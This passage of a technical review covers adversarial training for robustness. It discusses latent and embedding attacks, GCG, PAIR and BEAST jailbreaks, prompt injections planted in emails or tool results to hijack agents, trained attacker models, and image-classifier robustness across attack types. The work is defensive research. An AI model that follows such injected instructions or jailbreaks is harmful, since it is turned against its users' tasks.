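Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, alters a model's activations rather than its input. Activations are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Their attack pushed the model away from the right answer in any direction. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) pushed it toward a particular harmful answer. They expected attacks on activations to work better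 because deeper layers represent more abstract features than the input does.

Their version attacks four layers at once with PGD, each with its own limit, and adds embedding attacks as well. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, they compared it with plain refusal training, which uses no attacks:

| Test attack | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 3.9% | 0.9% |
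| PAIR | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 13.5% | 6.8% |

The attacks made training take nine times as many passes. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, training still needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Pass counts overstate the difference because a GPU can test many GCG candidates in parallel, while PGD steps have to run one after another. Sheshadri and colleagues tested only these two sizes, from two generations of Llama.

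Training on embedding attacks doesn't always help. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried it against prompt injection, in which an email or web page contains instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. They inserted ten adjustable embeddings into each injected text and tested six variations on an 8-billion-parameter model. Simple text injections then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks. One variation also cut the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 46.7% to 25.9%. These results may differ from those of Xhonneux and colleagues because the latter slightly shifted existing embeddings instead of adding new ones.

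### Short and weak attacks

A developer can also keep training on text attacks but shorten the text each attack adds. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the training attacks can be much shorter than the attacks a model will face. If the model has to resist added text of length $M$, training on lengths proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ should be enough. To resist attacks four times as long, the training attacks need only be twice as long.

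Their proof concerns the kind of simplified transformer that Zhang and colleagues studied. The attacker appends $M$ altered examples to the regression problem in the prompt. The result follows from how the model's weights respond to training:

- For given weights, the error that an attack can cause grows as $M_{\text{test}}^2$ times the square of the weights.
- Training against longer attacks shrinks the weights, roughly in proportion to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$.
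- Together, these make the error grow as $M_{\text{test}}^2/M_{\text{train}}^4$, which stays constant if $M_{\text{train}}$ grows as $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$.

The result is a loose upper bound on the error, never less than four times the error of a model that always predicts zero. Shrinking the weights also moves predictions toward zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the robust model is still useful.

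The experiments are better evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five chat models on GCG attacks of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them on attacks of 5 to 120 tokens. The success rate of GCG attacks rose with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the lengths of the test and training attacks, with correlations above 0.7 on all five models. Training on 20-token attacks cut the success rate of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30%.

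Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token attacks, 13.8 hours with 20-token attacks and 20.4 hours with 50-token attacks. Each token added about 14 minutes to a base of about nine hours, so cutting attacks from 50 tokens to 5 saved only about half the time. All five models in the study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the square-root rule or the time saved depends on model size.

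A shorter attack search saves more compute but carries a greater risk of catastrophic overfitting. For images, training with one-step attacks takes about a tenth of the compute that ten-step attacks need, according to Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*. In catastrophic overfitting, a network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to other attacks within a few passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues traced the problem mainly to images that the network classifies with low confidence. They prevented it by allowing smaller changes to those images and larger changes to the rest. Their network then scored 59.3% against 50-step PGD, compared with 55.2% for a method that trains on ten-step attacks. These comparisons use only one small network, ResNet-18. AdvXL, a method for training large image classifiers,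 uses weak attacks for most of its training and adds a shorter stage with stronger ones.

For language models, the evidence on weak attacks is mixed. Xhonneux and colleagues found that training with one-step attacks on embeddings gave about as much robustness as training with ten-step attacks, with slightly more damage to the model's usefulness. But Howe and colleagues' training on random strings never met the 10% target against GCG, which suggests that some attacks are too weak to work, however many examples are used.

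### Reusing attacks from a smaller model

A developer can find attacks on a small model and train a large model on them, which avoids running the search on the large model. In the following invented example, finding an attack takes 1,000 forward passes through a model with 1 billion parameters, and compute is measured in units of one such pass.

| Model to defend | Compute per example, fresh attacks | Compute per example, reused attacks |
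|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| 10 billion | 10,030 | 1,030 |
| 100 billion | 100,300 | 1,300 |
| 1 trillion | 1,003,000 | 4,000 |

With reuse, the compute per example hardly grows with model size until training on the attacks takes up a large share of it. After that, it grows as fast as it would without reuse, but from a much lower level. The calculation assumes that training the large model on an attack found on the small one helps as much as training it on a new attack found on the large model itself.

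Chen and colleagues put this into practice in October 2026, with a new loss called SecPO. Each training example has a good response, which follows the user's request, and a bad one, which follows the injected instruction. An earlier defense, Meta-SecAlign, trained on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one, and measures progress from what the original model would do on the same attacked input. Since the original model is easy to hijack, this is a poor starting point. SecPO measures progress from the original model's behavior on the clean input $x$:

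$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x')}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

$x'$ is the attacked input, $y_w$ is the good response and $y_l$ is the bad one. $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DPO uses the same formula with $x$ in place of $x'$.

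Suppose the original model prefers the bad response by 40 units of log-probability on the attacked input, and the good response by 190 on the clean one. DPO measures improvement from the first of these preferences, and SecPO from the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the setting Chen and colleagues used, the training signal nearly vanishes once the model has improved by 50 units. Under DPO, the model then prefers the good response by only 10 units, compared with 240 under SecPO. In a real comparison on the same data, DPO lowered the log-probability of bad responses to about −400 and SecPO to about −700. In CAPO, Xhonneux and colleagues had also given the original model the unattacked prompt, because training was unstable otherwise.

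Chen and colleagues adapted PAIR to find strong attacks. For each of 19,157 examples, an attacker model proposes injections, the model in training responds, and a judge model scores the response and suggests improvements. Eight searches run for 30 rounds each, and training uses the best of the 240 attempts. The model in training therefore generates about 4.6 million responses. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the whole run took 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. That figure excludes computation for the attacker and judge, which were Gemini models running on Google's servers.

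Chen and colleagues then inserted the saved injections into training data for Qwen3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters. Training took 56 GPU-hours (7 hours on 8 GPUs). If running time grows in proportion to parameters, a run with fresh attacks would have taken about 970 GPU-hours, or 17 times as many.

The next table gives attack success rates on 1,024 instruction-following tasks. Genetic and TAP are search attacks that make up to 800 attempts per task, while PISmith trains a separate attacker model that gets 10 attempts.

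| Model | Training attacks | Loss | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Fixed templates | DPO | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| 8 billion | Fresh | DPO | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| 8 billion | Fresh | SecPO | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| 27 billion | Fixed templates | DPO | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| 27 billion | Reused | DPO | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
| 27 billion | Reused | SecPO | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

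Reused attacks clearly helped the larger model. The cleanest evidence comes from SecOPD, a different training method that Chen and colleagues ran twice on the 27-billion-parameter model, changing only the injections. Genetic's success rate was 86.7% with SecOPD's original injections and 34.4% with the saved ones.

It is harder to tell how much protection the large model lost by training on reused attacks, because Chen and colleagues didn't also train that 27-billion-parameter model on fresh ones. They did train the small model on fresh attacks, but it comes from a different family and had different training settings. With DPO, reused attacks protected the large model less against Genetic and TAP than fresh attacks protected the small one, but more against PISmith. With SecPO, the two models ended up about equally robust to Genetic and TAP. Reuse could well reduce protection, since the saved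 attacks target weaknesses the small model had as it trained, and a large model that learns to resist them gets no new ones.

The most striking result comes from AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools such as email while an attacker plants instructions in the data. The Genetic attack succeeded in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%) against the 27-billion-parameter SecPO model and 63 of 80 (78.8%) against the Meta-SecAlign version, a difference far too large to be chance. But the two models differ in both the loss and the training attacks, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed. On the instruction-following tasks, where the table reports the two effects separately, the new loss helped more against Genetic, and the stronger training attacks helped more against PISmith.

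### Training a model to write attacks

A developer can also reuse the attacker instead of its attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained a model to write prompt injections. The attacker may change one tool result or a few files that the defending model will read. It tests ideas on the defender, then submits a final attack. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker if the injection works, and rewards the defender for resisting it and finishing the original task. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new methods.

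In smaller experiments, defenders trained this way became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against an attacker with fixed parameters. An attacker trained against a single defender often learned only a narrow set of tricks, so the full run used many defenders.

The full run took about as much compute as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one family of attacks, which imitate the model's own reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. GPT-5.1 was not trained on attacks from such a strong attacker, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

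Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders, then replayed the attacks that beat each one on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer because the attacker had tailored them to each defender. A fixed list of saved injections may therefore work poorly against a new model, whereas a trained attacker can adapt to it.

Training an attacker takes a lot of compute, but a developer can use the same attacker to train several models. How much the compute grows with the size of the defender depends on whether a stronger defender needs a stronger attacker. OpenAI has used increasing compute to train increasingly strong attackers since GPT-5.2, which suggests that attacker training has to be repeated. Wallace and colleagues don't report how the compute varies with model size.

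Smaller teams have had less success with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues consider it almost infeasible outside the leading companies. They note that one such method, ARLAS, had a reported gain of only about 1% on AgentDojo, even against weak attacks.

### The missing size comparison

None of these studies used the same recipe to train several sizes of model from one family, so none of the methods that save compute has a measured scaling exponent. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* recommends at least five sizes that span a factor of 100. If results scatter around the fitted line by a factor of 1.8, as individual Pythia runs did, the paper's formula for expected precision gives the exponent a margin of about ±0.5 for five sizes with one run each. That is too wide to distinguish 0.60 from 1, so each size would need several runs. Embedding attacks would be the easiest method to test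 this way, because they need little enough compute to repeat many times on every Pythia model.

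## Protection against unseen attacks in image models

The scaling laws for CIFAR-10 describe robustness to changes within the limit used in training. Real attackers choose their own methods. For example, online advertisers alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. Large models might keep more of their robustness against such attacks than small models do.

### Four distances from the training attack

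An unseen attack can be close to the training attack or far from it. From nearest to farthest, it can be:

- A stronger run of the same attack, such as the 2,000 steps of PGD in Xie and Yuille's tests.
- Another algorithm under the same limit. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, in the 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, tested DINOv2, a large image model with no adversarial training. It scored 15.3% under PGD but 0.0% under two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack. A ResNet-50 with adversarial training fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%.
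- Another norm or size of change, such as an l2 attack on a network trained against l-infinity attacks.
- Another kind of change, such as warping the image, recoloring it or covering parts of it with snow.

Running an attack for longer or switching to another attack algorithm mainly tests whether the measured robustness is real, while using other norms or other kinds of image change tests whether it extends to inputs outside the set $S$ that the training attack searched.

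### Why l-infinity training helps against other norms

On ImageNet, researchers usually train with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 and also test with an l2 limit of 2 and an l1 limit of 75, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so we can treat it as a point in 150,528-dimensional space.

The l-infinity limit allows every point in a small cube around the image, and the l2 limit allows every point in a ball. Neither shape contains the other. The ball has a radius of 2, so it extends past the cube's faces, which are only 0.016 from the center. The cube's corners are about 6.1 from the center, well outside the ball.

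An l2 attack stays inside the cube if it spreads its changes widely enough. If it changes $k$ values equally, each one moves by $2/\sqrt{k}$, which is within 4/255 when $k$ is at least about 16,300, or 11% of the values. An l1 attack that changes $k$ values equally moves each one by $75/k$, so it stays inside the cube when $k$ is at least 4,800, or 3%. Training against l-infinity attacks therefore covers widely spread l2 and l1 attacks but not concentrated ones. For example, an l2 attack can change four values all the way from 0 to 1, and an l1 attack can change 75 values that much.

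How much a concentrated attack achieves depends on the network. Take a linear classifier with weights $w_i$. The three attacks can lower its score by at most

$$\epsilon_\infty \sum_i |w_i|, \qquad \epsilon_2 \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}, \qquad \epsilon_1 \max_i |w_i|$$

where $\epsilon_\infty$, $\epsilon_2$ and $\epsilon_1$ are the three limits. Suppose the classifier gives a weight of 1 to some pixel values and ignores the rest:

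| Values the classifier uses | l-infinity attack | l2 attack | l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 63 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 157 | 200 | 75 |
| All 150,528 | 2,361 | 776 | 75 |

If a classifier uses every input value equally and resists the l-infinity attack, it also resists the l2 and l1 attacks, but a classifier that uses only 1,000 values can resist the l-infinity attack and still fail against the other two. Real networks are more sensitive to some pixels than to others, and an l1 attack can target the most sensitive ones. This may be why l1 accuracy is usually the lowest of the three.

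Nothing in this argument mentions the number of parameters. Size would help only if larger networks learned to spread their sensitivity more evenly.

### AdvXL

The largest test so far used AdvXL, a training method that Wang, Li and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (CVPR 2024). Their largest model, a vision transformer called ViT-g, has 1 billion parameters, while earlier robust ImageNet models had at most about 200 million. They trained it on DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion images from the web.

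Web images come with captions instead of class labels, so the researchers used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. They kept this encoder fixed and trained the vision transformer to match each image to its caption, while the attack altered the image to break the match.

AdvXL's long first stage uses small images, usually 112 by 112 pixels, and attacks of only one or two PGD steps. Shrinking an image from 224 to 112 pixels on each side cuts the compute for each pass to about a quarter. The short second stage uses full-size ImageNet images and three-step attacks. In a trial with a smaller transformer, ViT-B, the first stage alone gave 39.3% robust accuracy, and adding the second raised it to 52.5%. Training at full size throughout reached 54.5% but took about four times as much compute.

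ViT-g reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. The previous best was 59.6%, from a model that used about a twelfth as much compute. Wang and colleagues estimate that training with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute as their method.

The model also did much better on l2 and l1 attacks, although it had trained only on l-infinity attacks:

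| Model | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 224 pixels | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L, tested at 320 pixels | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL ViT-H | 69.8% | 69.8% | 46.0% |
| AdvXL ViT-g | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels, a convolutional network with 198 million parameters, had the previous best l2 and l1 results among models trained against l-infinity attacks. ViT-g improved on those results by 14.2 points for l2 and 12.9 points for l1.

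The first two rows show the same network tested on images of different sizes. A larger image has more pixel values, but the l2 and l1 limits stay the same, so the attacker can change each value less on average. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that the gain in l2 robustness from larger images almost disappears if the l2 limit grows with the image. AdvXL's training ended on 336-pixel images, so the 320-pixel results are the fairer comparison.

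### Model size, data and training length

Wang and colleagues also trained smaller models on less data. These runs help separate the causes of the improvement, though only for l-infinity attacks. The robust accuracies below are for a 20-step PGD attack. ViT-B has about 87 million parameters, while ViT-L normally has about 300 million and ViT-H about 630 million.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy |
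|---|---|---|
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 1.3 million images | 52.5% to 54.7% |
| ViT-L to ViT-H | 1.3 million images | 54.7% to 54.9% |
| 1.3 million to about 13 million images | ViT-L, training length | 54.7% to 56.1% |
| About three times longer first stage | ViT-L, about 13 million images | 56.1% to 58.3% |
| ViT-L to ViT-H | About 13 million images, longer first stage | 58.3% to 60.5% |
| About 1.3 billion images and a longer first stage | ViT-H | 60.5% to 68.2% |

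Going from ViT-L to ViT-H added almost nothing with 1.3 million images, but it added 2.2 points with ten times as many images and longer training. As in the CIFAR-10 laws, a larger network needs more data to be worth its compute. For ViT-H, more images and longer training together added 13.3 points, far more than any change in model size in the table.

The comparisons between sizes aren't fully controlled. ViT-H trained on two-step attacks in the first stage, while the smaller models trained on one-step attacks. ViT-H also trained on smaller images in the longer runs.

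Only ViT-H and ViT-g have published l2 and l1 results, and both trained on the same data for the same length of time. ViT-g took 1.6 times as much compute as ViT-H and scored 1.2 points higher against l-infinity attacks, 0.6 higher against l2 and 0.7 higher against l1. These differences are close to the sampling error, about 0.65 points for each accuracy near 70% on 5,000 test images. Most of the large gains on unseen attacks therefore came from something other than the last increase in size, but the published runs don't show how much came from data, training length or the choice of a transformer.

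### A greater fraction, or more to transfer?

A model can do better on unseen attacks because it is more robust in general, or because more of its robustness carries over. To tell these apart, divide its robust accuracy on the unseen attack by its robust accuracy under the limit used in training:

$$T = \frac{R_{\text{unseen}}}{R_{\text{training}}}$$

For ConvNeXt-L at 320 pixels, $T$ is 56.2/59.4, or 0.95, for l2 and 0.57 for l1. For ViT-g, it is 0.99 for l2 and 0.66 for l1. $T$ can exceed 1 because an l2 limit of 2 may be easier to withstand than an l-infinity limit of 4/255, so it is useful only for comparing models under the same test limits.

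We can use this fraction to divide AdvXL's gains into two parts. If ViT-g had transferred the same fraction of its robustness as ConvNeXt-L, it would have scored 67.2% on l2 attacks and 40.4% on l1 attacks. So for l2, 11.0 of the 14.2 points gained came from having more robustness to transfer, and 3.2 came from transferring a greater fraction of it. For l1, the two parts were about equal, at 6.6 and 6.3 points.

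The larger fraction may have little to do with scale. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B with 87 million parameters on ordinary ImageNet, and the model's fractions were 1.04 for l2 and 0.66 for l1. AdvXL's transformer is more than ten times larger, but its fractions are no higher.

The results Singh and colleagues collected from their own and earlier networks allow more comparisons of this kind. Each row of the next table compares a small and a large network from the same team, with the same or nearly the same training length and number of attack steps. The last row is for AdvXL.

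| Network | Parameters (millions) | l2 fraction | l1 fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 25 → 69 | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.12 → 0.12 |
| XCiT | 26 → 104 | 1.11 → 1.04 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| ConvNeXt | 50 → 89 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.37 → 0.44 |
| ConvNeXt with convolutional stem | 29 → 89 | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.50 → 0.42 |
| ViT, earlier training method | 22 → 87 | 0.82 → 1.10 | 0.27 → 0.63 |
| ViT | 39 → 87 | 1.04 → 1.04 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
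| ViT with convolutional stem | 23 → 87 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 0.55 → 0.59 |
| AdvXL ViT | about 630 → 1,013 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.66 → 0.66 |

The fraction of robustness that transfers doesn't rise consistently with size. It rose a lot in one pair of transformers, stayed about the same in several other pairs, and fell in XCiT (another transformer design) and in the ConvNeXt networks with a convolutional stem. In that ConvNeXt pair, the larger network was 6.7 points better against l-infinity attacks but only 0.7 points better against l2 and 1.2 points worse against l1. In the other pairs, the larger network was more accurate under both unseen attacks, usually because it had more l-infinity robustness to carry over.

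Design mattered more than size in some cases. The stem is the first part of a network, which turns pixels into features. In a standard ConvNeXt or vision transformer, the stem cuts the image into separate patches, while a convolutional stem uses several layers of small filters. Switching the smallest ConvNeXt to a convolutional stem hardly changed the number of parameters. It raised l-infinity accuracy only from 48.6% to 49.5%, but it raised l2 accuracy from 38.0% to 48.4% and l1 accuracy from 14.9% to 24.5%. Singh and colleagues don't know why the stem has such a large effect.

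A change in training method can also improve robustness to the attack seen in training while reducing robustness to unseen ones. Starting the small ConvNeXt without the new stem from an ordinary trained network, rather than from random parameters, raised its l2 accuracy from 28.9% to 42.4%. Adding heavy augmentation, which distorts and mixes the training images, then raised l-infinity accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered l2 accuracy by 4.3. If a large model is trained differently from a small one, such effects can easily be mistaken for effects of size.

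### Attacks of a different kind

Norm limits describe only small numerical changes to pixels. In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with six attacks: l1 changes, warping, fog, snow, patterned noise, and changes to the image's compressed JPEG data. Each attack searches for the most harmful version of its distortion. The snow attack, for instance, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes.

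Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the score is a model's accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy that adversarial training on the same attack had achieved. Both accuracies are summed over six sizes of change to the image. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained for that attack.

They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes with increasingly large l-infinity limits:

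| Training limit | Score against l-infinity attacks | Average score against the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4/255 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The scores rose together up to a limit of 4/255. Beyond 8/255, the network improved against l-infinity attacks at first but got worse against the others. Training against l2 attacks did better on the six test attacks, with a best average of 50.7. The linear classifier above suggests one possible reason. Its resistance to l-infinity attacks depends on keeping the sum of its absolute weights small, which it can do by relying on fewer pixels, but this leaves it more exposed to concentrated changes.

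Resisting one type of attack may sometimes unavoidably conflict with resisting another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves this for a simple task with one strong feature and many weak ones. A classifier can resist l-infinity changes by relying on the strong feature, but then an attacker can hide that feature by shifting the image slightly. It can resist shifts by ignoring the places where the strong feature might appear, but then it has to rely on the weak features, which l-infinity changes can overwhelm. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's size, so adding parameters would not remove the conflict in that task.

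Results also depend on the size of the changes tested, so *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) recommends testing a wide range. Kang and colleagues give the example of a network trained on l2 attacks that seemed to resist small warps well but not large ones.

### Robustness that large models already have

For attacks such as snow and warping, the simple fraction can overstate the benefit of adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues expanded ImageNet-UA to eight main attacks and found that larger models resist them better even without adversarial training. Average accuracy under attack rose from 9.8% to 19.1% as ConvNeXt-V2 grew from 29 million to 198 million parameters. Larger models in the same family had almost no robustness to l-infinity attacks.

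A better measure for these attacks is the accuracy gained from adversarial training on unseen attacks, divided by the accuracy gained on the l-infinity attack. Each gain is the adversarially trained model's accuracy minus the ordinary model's. This ratio can be calculated from the published results for ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, and ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, assuming that the ordinary ConvNeXt-B scores about zero against l-infinity attacks, as similar networks do.

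| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks, ordinary training | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Unseen attacks, adversarial training | 10.0% | 22.3% |
| l-infinity attack, adversarial training | 38.9% | 58.0% |
| Simple fraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Fraction based on gains | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The larger model transfers much more of its robustness as measured by the simple fraction, but the difference disappears once we subtract the robustness each model had without adversarial training. The equal fractions could be a coincidence, since the two models differ in design and training limit as well as size, but the example shows how large the correction can be.

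*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, by Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), compares models without adversarial training more broadly. They tested 36 vision models on color changes, geometric masks, pasted objects, artistic styles and common image corruptions. The attack success rate fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. In a fit that included both model size and the amount of training data, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a fall of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a fall of only 0.5.

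Unlike the attacks in ImageNet-UA, these don't search for the most harmful version of a change. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their attacks with and without this search. Without it, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2% and one trained on l-infinity attacks scored 40.6%. With it, the ordinary network scored 1.6% and the adversarially trained one 10.0%. Adversarial training therefore lowered the score against random changes but raised it against optimized ones, so the size trend that Zimmerli and colleagues found may not apply to adversarially trained models.

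Three ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned on images covered with geometric masks handled masks of new shapes but not new colors. All three were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger network would have learned a more general defense.

### Smaller networks that did better

The clearest evidence against an advantage for larger models comes from CIFAR-10. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Like Kang and colleagues, they compared each model's performance on an attack with that of a model trained on that attack, in their case a ResNet-18. They reported the average and the worst ratio over all the attacks.

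To study the effect of model size, Dai and colleagues trained ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers on attacks limited by perceptual distance, a measure of how different two images look. The two smaller networks generally had higher scores on the whole set of attacks. Larger networks also had no consistent advantage when trained on l-infinity and l2 attacks. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the types of attack used in training.

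That may be only part of the explanation. The two larger networks also had lower clean accuracy, which suggests that they trained less well in general. They are built from a different type of block, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. CIFAR-10's own training set is also too small for large robust networks to perform as well as they could.

Adding a million synthetic images to a ResNet-18's training data clearly raised its average score but left its worst-case score about the same. Among 16 published defenses, the highest average score was 67.8 out of 100, but the highest worst-case score was only 3.3. Each defense was less accurate than random guessing against at least one attack.

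## Protection against unseen attacks in language models

Larger image classifiers usually did better against unseen attacks because they were more robust to the attacks they were trained on. The fraction of that robustness that transferred to unseen attacks showed no steady trend with size. Howe and colleagues ran similar tests on language models, changing the length of the attack, then the algorithm, then the place where the attack adds its text. Greater size helped in only some of these tests.

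### Longer attacks and a different algorithm

The smallest change to the training attack is to run it for longer. The main tests in the final version did this, running GCG for 128 steps when training used at most 64, and models of every size kept their protection.

In a July 2024 post, Howe and colleagues reported a larger difference when they trained models on 10-step GCG and tested them on 30-step GCG. On IMDB, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against the larger models after ten rounds of training, but levelled off near 50% against the smaller ones. The gap was narrower on Spam. The larger models also resisted the 10-step attack better, so their advantage against the 30-step attack may reflect that greater robustness rather than better transfer.

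BEAST, a different algorithm, builds its text one token at a time. It keeps seven candidate strings, extends each with seven possible next tokens, and keeps the best seven of the resulting 49. After 25 repetitions it has tried about 1,200 strings, compared with about 16,000 for a 128-step GCG attack. It draws the tokens from a small language model, so the added text tends to look less like gibberish.

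Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, in proportion to their robustness against GCG. This protection was still growing when training stopped, and model size neither helped nor hurt. But this is an easy test, because BEAST is weaker than GCG and, like GCG, puts its text at the end of the prompt. The SecPO models also resisted search attacks not used in their training, though that study didn't compare sizes within a family.

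### Training on random strings

Transfer from a weak training attack to a stronger one is harder. Howe and colleagues trained models against RandomToken and tested them against GCG, once for the workshop paper and again for the final version, and got opposite results on the effect of model size.

| | July 2024 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings tried per training example | Up to 1,280 | Up to 1,024, rising to 2,048 |
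| Rounds of training | 10 | 5 to 250, more for smaller models |
| Test attack | 10-step GCG | 128-step GCG |
| GCG success against small models | Still near 70% or higher after 10 rounds | From above 95% to below 75% |
| GCG success against large models | Below 25% after 4 rounds | Improved less than for small models |

In the workshop paper, protection from adversarial training began to transfer to unseen attacks at about 100 million parameters. Howe and colleagues compared this transfer to abilities that appear only in sufficiently large models.

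The longer test attack probably explains part of the reversal. A large model trained on random strings may withstand 10 steps of GCG and still fail against 128 steps. The number of training rounds also matters, because the smallest model trained for 250 rounds and the largest for only 5, so the small models had far more chances to learn from RandomToken.

The small models gained more in the final version, but they did not necessarily end up more robust. The team suspects that the large models had already learned the simple defenses. If so, the large models started well ahead and the small ones were catching up.

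How much harder a larger model is to breach can depend on the attack, even when training stays the same. *Risk Under Pressure* tested Qwen2.5 chat models and found that larger models took 20 times as much compute to breach as smaller ones with GCG, but only 2.8 times as much with JailBroken. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each attempt on it should take roughly 14 times as much compute. If the ratios compare those two models, the largest withstood about 1.4 times as many GCG attempts as the smallest, but fewer JailBroken attempts.

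### Moving the added text

Large models showed their clearest advantage when the threat model changed. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on GCG attacks placed at the end of the text, then tested them on attacks inserted 90% of the way through. In a 200-token email, about 20 of the original tokens would follow the attack.

On Spam, large models kept most of their robustness after this move. Small models improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. When the attack was placed at the start, no model's robustness transferred reliably. Howe and colleagues suggest that even larger models might achieve this transfer, since transfer to the 90% position improved with size. However, they tested the start position only once per model and only up to 2.6 billion parameters, whereas the 90% test on Spam went up to 6.7 billion.

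The way these models process text may explain why the start is so much harder. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the numbers computed for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. Text added at the end therefore leaves the computation for the email unchanged, and the model can resist by giving the extra tokens little weight when it computes its answer. Text added at the start can change the computation for every token of the email, while text inserted at 90% can change it only for the last tenth. This would account for the order of difficulty, but Howe and colleagues didn't test it.

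### Easy and hard tasks

The task also affects how much size matters. On Spam, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, kept its protection when the attack moved to 90%. This fits the Pythia trend, since Pythia models of about that size also kept theirs. But the test was fairly easy, because even before adversarial training this attack succeeded less than about half the time against every Qwen2.5 model.

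On Harmless, the 0.5-billion-parameter model's protection did not transfer, and larger models had only limited success. This task is much harder, and no model reached 75% accuracy on its clean examples, while accuracy was above 83% on every task other than Helpful and Harmless. In the published plots, the moved attack still succeeded about half the time or more against Qwen2.5 models of every size, and about 70% of the time or more against Pythia.

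The model size at which transfer begins may depend on the task, since a model large enough for Spam can be too small for Harmless. Pretraining may also matter. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's developers used a lot of synthetic text from larger models, which could make the small models unusually robust on simple tasks.

### Do larger models learn a more general rule?

In the July 2024 post, Howe and colleagues suggested that larger models learn an abstract defense that smaller models can't learn, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they "look fishy". Their evidence was the transfer from random strings to GCG, a result that later reversed. The experiments with moved text support the related idea that large models learn to ignore irrelevant text in general, while small ones learn a surface cue, such as odd text at the end.

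The two rules predict different results in some of the tests but not in others:

| Test after training on GCG at the end | Model ignores odd text at the end | Model ignores irrelevant text anywhere | Result on Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST at the end | Protected | Protected | Protected at every size |
| GCG at 90% | Little protection | Protected | Large models mostly protected, small ones less so |
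| GCG at the start | No protection | Protected | No reliable protection at any size |

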